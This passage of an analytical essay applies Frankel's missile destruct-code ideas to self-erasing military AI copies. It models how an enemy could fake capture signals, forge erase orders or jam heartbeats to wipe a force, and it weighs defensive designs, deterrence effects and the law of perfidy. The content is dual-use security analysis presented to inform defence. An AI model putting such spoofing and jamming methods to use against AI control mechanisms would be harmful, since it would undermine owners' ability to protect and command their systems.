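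If the number of tries at the destruct code were limited, a renegade who had launched a missile could use them all up on wrong codes, so that the genuine code no longer worked. This would prevent an abort, but it couldn't disarm the country that owned the missile, because the missile would keep flying.

Frankel also wanted to change the codes periodically, in case someone had stolen them. The missile would generate a new code and send it to the control center, disguised with a secret key that both already held. He illustrated the method with six bits, writing 1 where the code and key agree and 0 where they differ:

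code 011010, key 110110, message 010011

Anyone who has the key can recover the code by comparing the message with it in the same way, but the message looks like a random number to everyone else. This method, called a one-time pad, is unbreakable if the keys are random, secret and never reused. Each change of code therefore needs a new key at both ends, and the owner has to guard the stock of keys as carefully as the codes.

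An enemy could also record a destruct code when the owner transmits it. But if every missile has its own code, the recording is useless, because that code's missile has already been destroyed.

This deals well with guessing and interception, but the calculation assumes that an enemy can get past the lock only by sending the right number. Different codes would not help if all the receivers shared a flaw that let an enemy bypass the check. Fletcher's committee made a similar point about accidental launches in its 1961 U.S. Air Force report. Designers had quoted extremely small failure probabilities, which the committee thought had little meaning because the chance that the designers had overlooked the worst failure was much higher.

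### Spies and the wartime off switch

Power spoke of agents, and an agent could steal the codes instead of guessing them. Frankel argued that a spy at one missile field could get only that field's codes, which cover a small part of the force. The danger is greater further up the chain of command, where one office may hold codes for many missiles.

He proposed storing the codes in separate, hardened places. Launch codes have to stay close to the president, who may need them during an attack. A destruct code is most likely to be needed when no all-out attack has damaged communications, so the president could get it from somewhere else.

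Frankel also suggested splitting each code into *m* parts, any *n* of which could rebuild it. Suppose five centers hold one part each and any three parts will do. If a spy has a 5% chance of robbing each center, independently, the chance of the spy getting the code is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single center. The owner is also more likely to still have the code after an attack. If the attack has a 20% chance of destroying each center, again independently, at least three survive 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a single center. These numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful, because a spy in the office that creates the codes could copy them before anyone splits them.

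Careless handling can expose codes without any spy. Fletcher's committee found that people at launch control centers and silos did not follow consistent rules for handling codes. Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* reports that in 1993, unauthorized people aboard an airborne command post had access to the book of unlock codes because its custodian had mishandled it.

Frankel accepted that no principle could eliminate the risk of espionage. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, told him that a president would want to hear that there was no risk at all. To meet that demand, Frankel added a "disable code". The missile would obey the destruct code in peacetime and in a crisis. Once the president had irrevocably decided to launch, the control center would send the disable code. After that, the missile would ignore even a genuine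 destruct command, and no remote signal could turn the destruct mechanism back on.

Frankel's strongest argument is that once a missile had received the disable code, an enemy who had stolen every destruct code couldn't destroy it with them. Stealing the disable code wouldn't help the enemy destroy anything either. But a renegade could use that code to make a missile unstoppable, so Frankel suggested keeping it high in the chain of command even when lower commanders held launch codes.

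A surprise attack might damage the links that carry the disable code to the missiles, and any missile that didn't receive the code would fly with its destruct mechanism active. But the owner could send the code with the launch order, which has to get through anyway. Blair noted that a strike order containing the unlock code is only as long as a tweet, so another short code would add little to its length.

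A launch on warning, when a country fires before the incoming missiles have landed, is harder to protect. A destruct code is attractive here mainly because it would give leaders about 20 more minutes to find out whether the warning was false, so Frankel excluded this case from the rule about sending the disable code. But as long as the owner can destroy the missile in flight, an enemy with the stolen code can too. The owner has to give up either the ability to call off the attack or protection against a stolen code, and the disable code only lets it choose when.

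In peacetime, Frankel's proposal seems stronger than Power's objection, because if the destruct mechanism works only in flight, a stolen code is useless against missiles in their silos. The objection still has force in a launch on warning. How much depends on whether an unauthorized or mistaken launch is more likely than a theft of codes on the day they matter, and nobody has good estimates of either. Frankel thought that the chance of an unauthorized launch during the Cold War might have been close to that of an authorized one.

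### The other side must see that the weapon is gone

The cheapest way to neutralize a missile in flight would be to send a signal that disarms its warhead. Frankel rejected relying on this method alone, because the threatened country would still see a missile coming on its radar and might retaliate before learning that the warhead was disarmed.

In 2022, a missile flew from India into Pakistan and crashed there. It carried no nuclear warhead, but Inkstick's *can you hack a nuke* recounts that Pakistan didn't know that and scrambled its jets, while India said nothing. A signal that silently disarmed the missile would not have changed what Pakistani radar showed.

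Frankel worried that even an explosion might not convince the other side, because a country could stage a conventional blast that left the warhead intact and on course. His most convincing proof was to set off the nuclear warhead in space, at very low yield and near the highest point of its flight, so that satellites could detect the X-rays. The owner would also tell the other side the time and the missile's position and path, so that it knew where to look.

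Destroying the missile during the first few minutes, before foreign radar could see it, would avoid much of this. Frankel thought the owner might need longer than that to detect the launch, decide whether it was authorized and send the code.

### Later proposals

Former senator Sam Nunn proposed in 2001 that the United States, Russia and other countries install self-destruct devices on their nuclear missiles. Cole (2001), in *Strategic Weapons*, summarized Nunn's argument that the devices would protect against accidental and unauthorized launches more cheaply and effectively than a missile defense system. But a missile defense might stop another country's missile without that country's cooperation, while a destruct code helps only if the missile's owner has installed it and is willing to use it.

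John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Peter Levin, who runs a technology company, revived the idea in 2024. They wanted the Pentagon to include it in Sentinel, the program to replace the Minuteman. They argued that officials had underestimated how well engineers could now protect the missiles' hardware and software, and that a secure one-way radio link would let a president abort a mission after an accident or a reconciliation.

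Allen and Levin estimate that a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach Russia. It could receive a command for most of that time. As the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, hot ionized gas blocks radio signals until a few seconds before detonation. Allen and Levin consider 50 bits per second, the rate of satellite navigation signals, more than enough. At that rate, a 32-bit code would take 0.64 seconds, but a 256-bit authenticated message would take just over five, so there might be time for only one attempt after the blackout.

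Allen and Levin's strongest answer to the risk of forgery is that the owner could load new codes and procedures just before launch. An enemy who knew the design would still lack the key, and a spy would have less time to steal it. But somebody has to create those codes and deliver them to the people who might order an abort, and Power feared agents with inside knowledge. Allen and Levin's proposal also requires that nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics, which is one of the things Power doubted.

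Like Frankel, Allen and Levin want leaders to be able to undo a launch based on a false warning. They cite the false alarm of 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly disbelieved a satellite report of an American attack. If his superiors had launched in response, they could have stopped the missiles only if the destruct mechanism was still active, as it would have been under Frankel's rule for launch on warning. Aborting an attack after the two sides reconcile is harder to combine with Frankel's disable code, because an owner who had sent that code after a deliberate launch could no longer stop the missile. Allen and Levin also list disarming the warhead during descent as an option, but this would leave the other side with the uncertainty Frankel wanted to avoid.

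### What carries over to AI copies

An armed force could adopt most of Frankel's rules for codes. It could give each AI copy a different erase code, so that an enemy who read the code out of a captured copy could not use it on the others. It could also limit the number of tries, and store the codes in separate places to make it harder for one thief or traitor to order a mass erasure. Digital signatures would be safer still, because the copy would contain no erase code to steal.

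The numbers for a missile would have to change for an AI copy, because a missile is in flight for half an hour and a copy may be in the field for months. If a copy accepted five guesses a second, with no limit on tries, an attacker could make about 158 million guesses in a year. The chance of guessing a 32-bit code would then be 3.7%, so a force of 1,000 copies with separate codes would lose about 37. A 128-bit code would make the chance negligible and require almost no extra resources.

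Frankel's wartime off switch for the destruct mechanism suits AI copies much less well than missiles. Once a missile's owner has committed to a launch, turning off the mechanism loses little, because an enemy won't capture a missile in flight and study it. But an enemy is most likely to capture an AI copy during a war, so an owner who turned off self-erasure to protect its force from stolen commands would expose the weights when they most needed protection.

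Frankel's missile also responds only to commands. It has no sensor to detect capture, so nobody can set off the destruct mechanism by shaking the missile or drilling into it. If the radio goes silent, the missile keeps flying. A secure code would therefore not protect an AI copy that erases itself in response to a staged break-in or a blocked heartbeat signal.

In October 2010, a launch control center at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming disrupted contact with 50 nuclear missiles by transmitting in the wrong time slots. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) cites reports that the outage lasted about 45 minutes and took the intrusion alarms offline, although an airborne command post could still have launched the missiles. Security teams needed several hours to inspect every site and confirm that nobody had touched the missiles. DVIDS's *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch,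 Officials Say* reported that officials found no sign of malice. If the missiles had been built to disable themselves after half an hour without a signal from the center, the fault would have disabled all 50.

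## What does a spoofable trigger do to deterrence?

Building self-erasure into a force protects its weights from capture but gives the enemy a new way to disable it. Nobody has measured the size of either effect, so the model below uses invented numbers to illustrate the tradeoff, not to predict what would happen to a real force.

### When self-erasure pays

Over the course of one conflict, let *q* be the chance that the enemy seizes a copy, *d* the chance that the mechanism detects the seizure and erases the copy in time, and *L* the owner's loss if the enemy gets an intact one. Let *p* be the chance that the enemy tries to fake the trigger, *s* the chance that the attempt succeeds, and *V* the value of the force it would wipe out. Self-erasure pays when

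*q* · *d* · *L* > *p* · *s* · *V*

The left side is the average loss that erasure prevents, and the right side is the average loss it invites. Suppose the force is worth 100 and an intact captured copy costs the owner 10. If *q* = 0.2, *d* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.5, the two sides are equal when

*s* = (0.2 × 0.9 × 10) / (0.5 × 100) = 3.6%

With these numbers, an owner who gives a spoofing attempt better than about one chance in 28 should leave self-erasure out.

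It would be hard to be sure of staying under that limit. *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing* (Borja, 2019) quotes a 2018 US Government Accountability Office report which found that testers took control of new weapon systems with "relatively simple tools and techniques" and went largely unnoticed. This doesn't give a value for *s*, because taking control of a system isn't the same as setting off an erasure trigger, but it is a reason to doubt any claim that *s* is close to zero.

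The break-even value of *s* depends heavily on *L*. If captured weights would let the enemy beat half the force, *L* is 50 and the owner can tolerate an *s* of up to 18%. If the enemy already has the weights from somewhere else, *L* might be 1, and the limit drops to 0.36%.

The enemy also chooses *p*. If the trick is likely to work, the enemy will probably try it, and with *p* = 1 the break-even *s* is only 1.8%. A fuller model would treat this choice as part of a game. *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, does this for cyberattacks in a nuclear standoff. It starts from the game of chicken, in which each side hopes the other will back down, and is meant as a first step toward more complete models.

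A perfect imitation of a capture sets off the mechanism as often as a real capture does. In that case *s* equals *r* · *d*, where *r* is the chance that the enemy can get the false signal to the copies at all. The detection rate then cancels out of the inequality:

*q* · *L* > *p* · *r* · *V*

With the numbers above, *r* has to stay below 4%. A better detector doesn't help the owner against such an enemy unless it also makes the trigger harder to reach.

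### The same average, a different risk

The inequality compares averages, but two forces with the same average can face very different dangers. For example, two forces might each have 100 copies and face a spoof that works with probability 0.1. In one force, the spoof succeeds or fails independently on each copy. In the other, the copies share a trigger, so the spoof works on all of them or none.

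| | Separate outcomes | One outcome for all |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of survivors | 90 | 90 |
| Chance that fewer than 80 survive | about 0.08% | 10% |
| Chance that none survive | 1 in 10^100 | 10% |

Adding copies doesn't help the second force. With 1,000 copies and one shared trigger, the chance of losing everything is still 10%.

If the copies only patrol a border, the average may be a fair measure of the damage. But an enemy facing a retaliatory force mainly wants to know whether anything will strike back. Schelling (1980) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10% chance of survival. Both forces have 200 survivors on average, but the comparison assumes that the 2,000 bombers survive or are destroyed more or less independently. If a single event decided the fate of all 2,000, there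 would be a 90% chance that none survived.

Schelling also considered planning for a minimum expected number of missiles surviving an enemy's first strike. This makes sense for missiles in separate silos, which an enemy has to hit one by one. An owner whose copies share a trigger should instead plan around the probability that enough of them survive.

The American land-based missile force is designed to avoid a single point of failure. According to Borja, each launch control center directly controls about ten missiles but can communicate with its whole squadron of 50, so it can take over if another center fails. She distinguishes availability, which means a system works when its users need it, from confidentiality, which means its information stays secret. Self-erasure gives up some availability to gain confidentiality, but a retaliatory force needs availability most.

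### A weapon that can only disarm

Schelling held that a balance between two armed states is stable only if neither can destroy the other's ability to strike back by attacking first. Equal strength isn't enough. Two gunfighters in the Old West could each kill the other, but the one who shot first could survive, so each had a reason to draw first. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back, neither would gain by drawing first.

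Schelling called a weapon "profoundly defensive" if it can hurt people but can't damage the other side's striking force, because it gives its owner no incentive to strike first. Weapons that target missiles and bombers do create that incentive. Faking a capture signal is an extreme case, because it only disarms the other side. By Schelling's standard, that makes it a dangerous kind of attack even though it hurts nobody.

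Faking the capture signal might also look low-risk to a leader. Destroying 1,000 scattered machines by force would mean starting an open war, but wiping them would kill nobody directly, and the owner might mistake the wipe for a software fault. A leader who would never order a mass strike might approve the wipe, although no historical case is close enough to test this.

The nearest precedent is an alleged American program called CANOPY WING, described in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016), a preprint on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems. According to documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained, the program's methods included computer-simulated voices that would give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. If the documents were accurate, American planners considered false commands a serious way to help disarm a nuclear opponent.

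Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that the United States would have used these methods alone, because the Soviet Union would have recovered its communications and rushed to get its weapons ready. The deception made sense only alongside a strike that destroyed those weapons. A mass erasure would probably have the same limitation. It would kill nobody, but the enemy would gain most by attacking while the copies were blank.

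A third country might also want to trigger a wipe it could deny causing. Schelling mentions Arthur Lee Burns's work on how a mischievous outsider could provoke a war between two others through an act of unclear origin. An owner that lost its copies during a crisis would probably suspect its main rival.

### What the owner might do out of fear

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, compares the fear of surprise attack to that of an armed homeowner who meets an armed burglar at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling asked whether a small initial chance of attack could multiply as each side reacted to the other's fear. An owner who knows that one faked signal could wipe out its AI copies has a reason to use them early in a crisis.

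*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) lists this "use it or lose it" pressure among 21 ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation. Lindsay doesn't consider the pressure strictly rational. He argues that a government that learns it is losing its forces has more reason to negotiate, because escalation would bring further retaliation. He also notes that nuclear warning systems have produced hundreds if not thousands of false alarms without a launch, and he considers all 21 scenarios very unlikely.

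A failed spoofing attempt may be more dangerous than a successful one. In a scenario Lindsay calls foiled preemption, the victim discovers and defeats an attack on its command system, concludes that a nuclear strike is coming, and launches first. Suppose a spoofed signal erases three copies out of 100 before the owner stops it. The owner then has 97 working copies and good reason to think that the enemy tried to disarm it. An enemy that was only testing how the copies react to jamming could cause the same alarm, because the owner can't easily distinguish a test from the start of an attack.

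The owner might also fail to notice a successful attack. Gartzke and Lindsay think secret attacks are worse for stability than visible ones, because the victim keeps relying on a deterrent that no longer works. If the copies normally keep radio silence, the owner could stand firm in a crisis without knowing they had been erased. The enemy would know, so both sides would expect to win.

In most cyberattacks, the attacker can't clear up this misunderstanding, because a victim who learned how the attack worked could repair the weakness. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. It applies less to forced erasure. The enemy would have to keep the method secret before the attack, but afterward it could announce that the copies were blank and demand concessions, since disclosure wouldn't bring them back. The owner could check by contacting a few copies. Such an announcement would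 make a war through ignorance less likely, but the ability to make it would also make forced erasure more useful for blackmail.

An owner who fears a spoofed trigger could switch self-erasure off instead of using the copies early. Switching it off is often better in a crisis before fighting has started, because the enemy has few chances to seize a copy. If *q* falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and the other numbers stay the same, the break-even *s* drops from 3.6% to 0.36%. Once fighting starts, *q* rises and the owner will want erasure back on, but must then get an order to every copy, perhaps through jamming.

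Switching erasure off removes the owner's reason to act early, but the enemy may not know it is off. Schelling saw the same difficulty in any agreement to make warning systems less sensitive, because their sensitivity depends partly on how leaders will interpret the evidence, which no inspector can observe. If the owner announced that erasure was off and the enemy believed it, spoofing would become pointless, but the enemy would also learn that any copy it seized would keep its weights.

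### What might hold an enemy back

Self-erasure can discourage an attack, because an enemy who expects to find only a blank machine has less reason to seize one. In the model, this deterrence adds little to the case for self-erasure. Without self-erasure, the average loss from capture is 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the mechanism halves the chance of seizure and still erases 90% of seized copies, the average loss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.1. The owner then gains 1.9 instead of 1.8, and the break-even *s* rises from 3.6% to 3.8%. Even if all seizures stopped, it would reach only 4%. The model leaves out the vehicles and crews that the owner would no longer lose, which might matter more. But an owner who advertises self-erasure also tells the enemy that there is a trigger to look for.

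Doubt about the result is probably a stronger restraint. Suppose an enemy would gain 1 by attacking a disarmed owner and lose 99 by attacking one that could still retaliate. It should attack only if it is more than 99% sure that the copies are blank, so a spoof that works one time in ten is far too unreliable.

But the enemy can try the spoof first and attack only if it works. If a failed attempt has no downside and the enemy can clearly see the result, even a 10% chance of success is well worth taking, and ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 65% of the time. How tempting this is therefore depends on how well the enemy can tell an erased copy from a working one.

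Suppose all the copies go silent after the attempt. A blank force is always silent, but the owner might also have ordered a working force to keep radio silence. If that happens 20% of the time, the chance that the copies are blank is

(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 36%

The enemy could be 99% sure only if its opponent kept radio silence no more than about 0.1% of the time. Frankel wanted everyone to see that an aborted missile was gone, but the owner of a retaliatory force wants to hide its losses. However, an owner whose copies stay silent may not know which of them still work.

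Lindsay writes that an attack on a nuclear command system takes long reconnaissance, specialist knowledge and rehearsal to assure commanders that it will work. An enemy could rehearse on a captured machine, but a full test on the live force would reveal the method. He also expects that anyone who took the risk would want a fallback, such as weapons that could limit the damage if the operation failed, which makes other nuclear powers the most likely attackers. He considers the most dangerous pairing to be a strong nuclear power with good hackers against a state with a small arsenal and weak cyber defenses.

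None of this stops an enemy who is wrongly confident. In one of Lindsay's scenarios, an attacker overestimates how well its cyberattack has worked and launches a strike it expects to get away with. In the example above, an enemy who forgot that the copies might be keeping radio silence would think their silence meant it had won.

### Bringing the copies back

An owner with backups can restore erased copies, so a spoofed trigger may do much less damage than a physical attack. In the model, restoration lowers *V*, the value of the force lost. If the owner can restore 80% of the force before it needs it, *V* falls from 100 to 20 and the break-even *s* rises from 3.6% to 18%. Among the changes that keep the original *L*, this one strengthens the case for self-erasure the most.

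Restoring the erased copies in time is difficult. A copy that still has its encrypted weights and a working radio might need only a new key. If technicians have to visit each machine, 20 teams that can each repair five a day will need ten days for 1,000 copies. Even in peacetime, Stryker took about a month to recover from its mass wipe. An enemy who planned to attack while the copies were down would probably also jam the radio links and strike the roads.

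Backups also become targets. An owner who scatters the copies may still keep the spare keys in one or two well-known buildings. If all the spare keys are in one vault, and the enemy has a 30% chance of destroying it, the share of the force that the owner can expect to restore falls from 80% to 56%. *V* then rises to 44, and the break-even *s* drops to about 8%.

An enemy might do more damage by stealing a backup key than by destroying it. A captured copy that has erased its key still holds the encrypted weights. With the backup key, the enemy could read the weights that self-erasure was supposed to protect, and the owner might not know. Storing more backups of the key makes it less likely that an enemy will destroy them all, but also creates more places to steal one from.

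Restored copies also have the same trigger, so the enemy can wipe them again until the owner finds out how the enemy set it off and blocks that method. The owner could instead restore them with self-erasure switched off and accept the risk of capture.

### Sabotage that stops short of destruction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will hold back from a bid for AI dominance if they expect rivals to sabotage the project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their argument concerns the projects and data centers that produce advanced AI rather than weapons in the field, so applying it to self-erasing copies is an inference.

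They propose a ladder of actions that rises from espionage to covert sabotage, such as making chips fail more often, then to open cyberattacks, including deleting code, and finally to physical attacks on data centers. They favor improving the cyberattacks so that states don't have to resort to bombs. Because some of these attacks leave few signs and the results of training are hard to predict, a victim might blame bad luck. A forced erasure could count as either covert sabotage or an open cyberattack, depending on whether the owner recognized it as an attack.

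One objection is that sabotage doesn't hurt enough to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues, who argue that a state loses about as much by stopping its program as by having a rival sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still make a determined state spend money on protection and avoid the riskiest methods. The mildness of the attack causes a different problem for an owner of AI copies, because a government whose weapons were wiped without casualties might struggle to justify a violent response, and an enemy might count on that.

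The owner could threaten such a response in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have indicated they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja take this as evidence that deterrence can work without precise limits. But the threat is credible only if the owner has other forces that would survive the wipe.

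A retaliatory force would also need to know whom to strike. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that MAIM lacks the reliable attribution and retaliation of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need them, because states sabotage a project to stop it, not to avenge an earlier attack. That answer may be good enough for MAIM, but it doesn't help a force meant to retaliate.

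The two kinds of deterrence also call for opposite levels of protection. MAIM works only if AI projects stay open to sabotage, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise states against hardening their data centers. Schelling wanted retaliatory weapons to be as safe from attack as possible. A state could follow both pieces of advice if it kept its AI projects separate from its fielded copies. But if one data center both trained new models and stored backups for the deterrent force, an attack on the training could look like the start of an attack on that force.

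### Ruse or perfidy?

Faking a capture signal in wartime is probably a lawful ruse, as long as the enemy doesn't misuse a protected sign. The law of war allows a great deal of deception, including camouflage and decoys. But Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, bans killing, injuring or capturing an adversary through perfidy, which means making them believe that someone is entitled to legal protection, with the intent to betray that belief. The standard example is pretending to surrender and then opening fire.

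*AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), a Lieber Institute article by Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, examines how this applies when one machine deceives another. In its opening scenario, a convoy of uncrewed vehicles broadcasts medical codes, an AI system holds its fire, and the convoy then releases drones that kill the defenders. The article defines perfidy between AI systems as deliberately giving the other side's system a false sign of protected status that makes it comply with the law, then exploiting its restraint in a way that leads to human harm.

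A faked capture signal doesn't fit that definition, because its sender doesn't claim that anyone deserves protection. The copy erases itself because its owner wants to keep the weights secret, not because a law requires it. The erasure alone also doesn't kill, injure or capture anybody.

The article mainly argues that a machine can "rely" on a false signal in the legal sense even though it believes nothing. If so, an enemy can't excuse a deception merely because it fooled software. But perfidy is banned because soldiers who stop trusting white flags and red crosses may start shooting at people who display them. That reason hardly applies to capture signals, since the wounded and surrendering would be no less safe if armies stopped trusting their tamper sensors.

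The method could still make the act unlawful. Suppose enemy troops use a fake ambulance to reach a parked vehicle and stage a break-in. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), by Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, explains that misusing a protected emblem is a violation even if it harms and deceives no one. If the troops also used the ambulance to get close to the vehicle's crew and kill them, that would be perfidy.

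The law on forged erase commands is less clear, because the enemy pretends to be the owner. Kwik and Wiese describe two readings of the rule against using an opponent's own signs. The narrow reading covers only signs used in support of an attack. The broad reading also covers signs used to protect or impede military operations, which a forged command would do even if no attack followed. But lawyers haven't settled what counts as a sign in a computer network. They disagree about internet addresses, for example, and a stolen digital signature would raise the same question.

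Jamming a heartbeat involves no false message, so it is the hardest method to call perfidy. The 2026 article doesn't settle exactly where electronic warfare ends and perfidy begins. It also notes that the United States and Israel, which have not joined the treaty, dispute how much harm the ban requires. An owner therefore can't expect the law to keep an enemy from setting off its triggers.

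## Which designs reduce the danger, and at what cost?

The law probably won't stop an enemy from faking a capture, so the owner has to make faking harder or limit the damage when it works. The table compares the main designs with a copy that erases itself as soon as it detects a single sign of capture. Nobody seems to have tested these designs on a force of AI copies, so most of the entries are based on reasoning.

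| Design | Missed captures | False erasures | What an enemy must do to disable the force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sensors must agree | More | Far fewer | Fake both signs |
| Either of two sensors is enough | Far fewer | More | Fake one sign |
| Longer wait for a heartbeat | Captors get more time | Fewer | Jam for longer |
| Several signatures on an erase order | More, if the owner can't collect them | Fewer | Steal several keys |
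| Different triggers on different copies | Depends on the weakest trigger | Rarely all at once | Find several tricks |
| Limit on erasures at one time | More, if many copies fall together | Capped | Keep the attack going |
| Lock first, erase later | More, if captors can open a locked machine | Mostly temporary stoppages | Keep jamming |
| Part of the key kept elsewhere | Few, if the copy is off when seized | None that last | Block the copies' restarts |
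| Model that collapses when retrained | Captors can still run it | None from outside | Use some other attack |
| No self-erasure | Every capture, unless other protection holds | None | Jam or destroy the machines |

### Requiring more than one sign of capture

Suppose a machine has two sensors. Each detects 95% of captures and raises a false alarm on 1% of the occasions when nobody has seized the machine. If their errors are independent, the owner can choose between two rules:

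both must agree: 0.95² = 90.25% detected, 0.01² = 0.01% false alarms

either is enough: 1 − 0.05² = 99.75% detected, 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% false alarms

The first rule cuts false alarms a hundredfold but nearly doubles missed captures, from 5% to 9.75%. The second greatly reduces missed captures but nearly doubles false alarms. With three sensors and a majority vote, the machine would detect 99.3% of captures with 0.03% false alarms, better than a single sensor on both measures, but it would need more hardware, weight and power.

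This calculation doesn't hold if a single cause can trigger both sensors. If a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from something that triggers both, such as a hard frost or a power surge, both will give a false alarm at once about 0.11% of the time, eleven times the calculated rate. Adding more sensors won't help if they react to the same causes.

An enemy will look for a single cause that can set off more than one sensor. For example, a strong enough jammer could set off both a heartbeat receiver and a tamper sensor that monitors radio waves inside the case, even though the two devices seem very different.

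It would work better to have a copy erase itself only when the heartbeat stops and a mechanical sensor inside the machine also detects a break-in. An enemy could then no longer erase every copy just by destroying the heartbeat transmitter, but would also have to visit each machine and stage a break-in. The design also helps captors, though, because they have to defeat only one of the two checks. If they leave the antenna connected while they drill through the case, heartbeats keep arriving and the copy doesn't erase itself. The owner can counter this by sending each copy its own heartbeat and stopping the one for the missing machine, but only once somebody notices that it is missing.

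*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) applies a similar rule to processors. Two rival blocs of states would each build a security processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would achieve little by itself. But a fault in either processor could lock the device, and so could a supplier that deliberately made its processor's output differ.

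### How long should a copy wait for a heartbeat?

If a copy erases itself after *T* hours without a heartbeat signal, a captor has up to *T* hours with it while it still works, and a jammer must block the signal for *T* hours to trigger the erasure. Ideally, *T* would be shorter than the fastest break-in and longer than the longest outage. No such value exists if an enemy can break into a machine in ten hours and jam the signal for three days.

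A longer wait works much better against accidents than against jamming. Suppose each of 1,000 copies loses contact once a week, and the chance that an outage lasts more than *T* hours is *e*^(−*T*/6), so the average outage lasts six hours. The expected false erasures in a year are

*T* = 24: 52,000 × *e*^(−4) ≈ 952

*T* = 72: 52,000 × *e*^(−12) ≈ 0.3

Tripling the wait almost eliminates the accidents, but a jammer only has to keep going three times as long.

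The owner could also give each copy a different, secret waiting time. If the times are spread evenly between one and ten days, a two-day blackout erases only about 11% of the copies, and the owner has eight more days to restore the signal before the last copies erase themselves. The spread also helps captors. Someone who seizes ten copies has a 92% chance of getting at least one that waits more than eight days, and they need only one because all the copies have identical weights.

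A hidden copy could receive heartbeats without transmitting anything that might reveal its position. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, a talk about securing AI chips, suggested that satellites could constantly broadcast signed data. A machine would receive it through a data diode, hardware that lets data in but not out. He had location checks in mind, but the same arrangement could deliver heartbeats. The drawback is that the owner wouldn't know which copies had received them.

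### Several signatures for an erase order

An owner could require many signatures to erase a copy but only a few to keep it running. Aarne and Petrie propose something similar for the rules on AI chips. All the approvers, probably major states or blocs, would have to sign any change to the rules, but a smaller share, such as a majority, could extend the existing ones.

Suppose three command posts each hold a key. An erase order needs all three signatures, while a heartbeat needs only one. A thief has a 5% chance of stealing each key, an attack has a 20% chance of destroying each post, and all these events are independent.

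| | One post | Three posts |
|---|---|---|
| A thief can forge an erase order | 5% | 0.0125% |
| The owner can still send a real erase order after an attack | 80% | 51.2% |
| All heartbeats stop after an attack | 20% | 0.8% |
| A thief can forge heartbeats | 5% | 14.3% |

This arrangement protects the force well against a mass erasure, but it makes captures more dangerous. The owner often can't order a real erasure after an attack, and a captor with one stolen key can keep a seized copy running. Frankel's split codes, which need only some of the parts, would reduce the first problem.

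Limiting how fast erase orders can be signed would help even if a thief had every key. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a secure processor that records what it has signed, so the approver can't secretly sign two conflicting updates. The processor could also be limited to signing, say, 20 erase orders an hour, each for a single copy. A thief would then need 50 hours to erase 1,000 copies. At Stryker, where intruders reportedly wiped nearly 80,000 devices in three hours, a limit of 100 an hour would have limited the loss to about 300. But at 20 orders an hour, an owner who really did lose a base with 200 copies would have to wait ten hours for the last order.

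### Different triggers and a protected reserve

A limit on orders doesn't limit erasures triggered by sensors or timers, because a copy that has lost contact can't tell how many others have already erased themselves. The owner can still limit the damage by giving different groups of copies different triggers. If an enemy has a 10% chance of finding a trick that works on a given design, and each design's chance is independent of the others, splitting the force equally among four designs cuts the chance of losing every copy from 10% to 0.01%. However, it raises the chance of losing at least a quarter of the force from 10% to 34%.

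Variety can make captures worse, because a leak from any group exposes the weights that all the groups share. In the earlier example, a force of 1,000 copies had a leak risk of just under 10% when the mechanism failed on one capture in a hundred. If a quarter of the copies had a weaker trigger that failed on one capture in twenty, the risk would be about 18%. An enemy who knew which copies had the weaker trigger would target them.

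A simpler limit is to build some copies without any trigger, so that no signal can erase them. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 have none. If each still has a 1% chance of being seized, the chance that at least one falls into enemy hands is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

and protecting the other 800 achieves little. The reserve makes sense only where capture is very unlikely. At a 0.01% chance per copy, the risk falls to 2%. But such places are probably few, and an enemy can bomb a handful of depots more easily than a thousand scattered machines.

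### Locking before erasing

A copy that suspects capture could first lock itself. It would stop working and clear the readable weights from its memory, but keep the encrypted weights and the key inside its protected enclosure. A signed message from the owner would unlock it. Only stronger evidence, such as a drill coming through the wall, would make it erase the key.

In the earlier model, immediate erasure paid only if a spoofing attempt had less than a 3.6% chance of success. Suppose captors can break open one locked machine in five, which lowers the share of captures that end safely from 90% to 72%. If the owner can restart 95% of a locked force before needing it, the value at risk falls from 100 to 5, and the break-even chance of a successful spoof becomes

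*s* = (0.2 × 0.72 × 10) / (0.5 × 5) = 57.6%

That is a large improvement, but only if the unlock message gets through. If the enemy keeps jamming until the day the owner needs the force, the locked copies are as useless as erased ones. The value at risk is then 100 again and the limit falls to 2.9%, slightly worse than with immediate erasure. Locking therefore suits a patrol force better than a retaliatory force, because an enemy would try to stop a retaliatory force for only a few hours.

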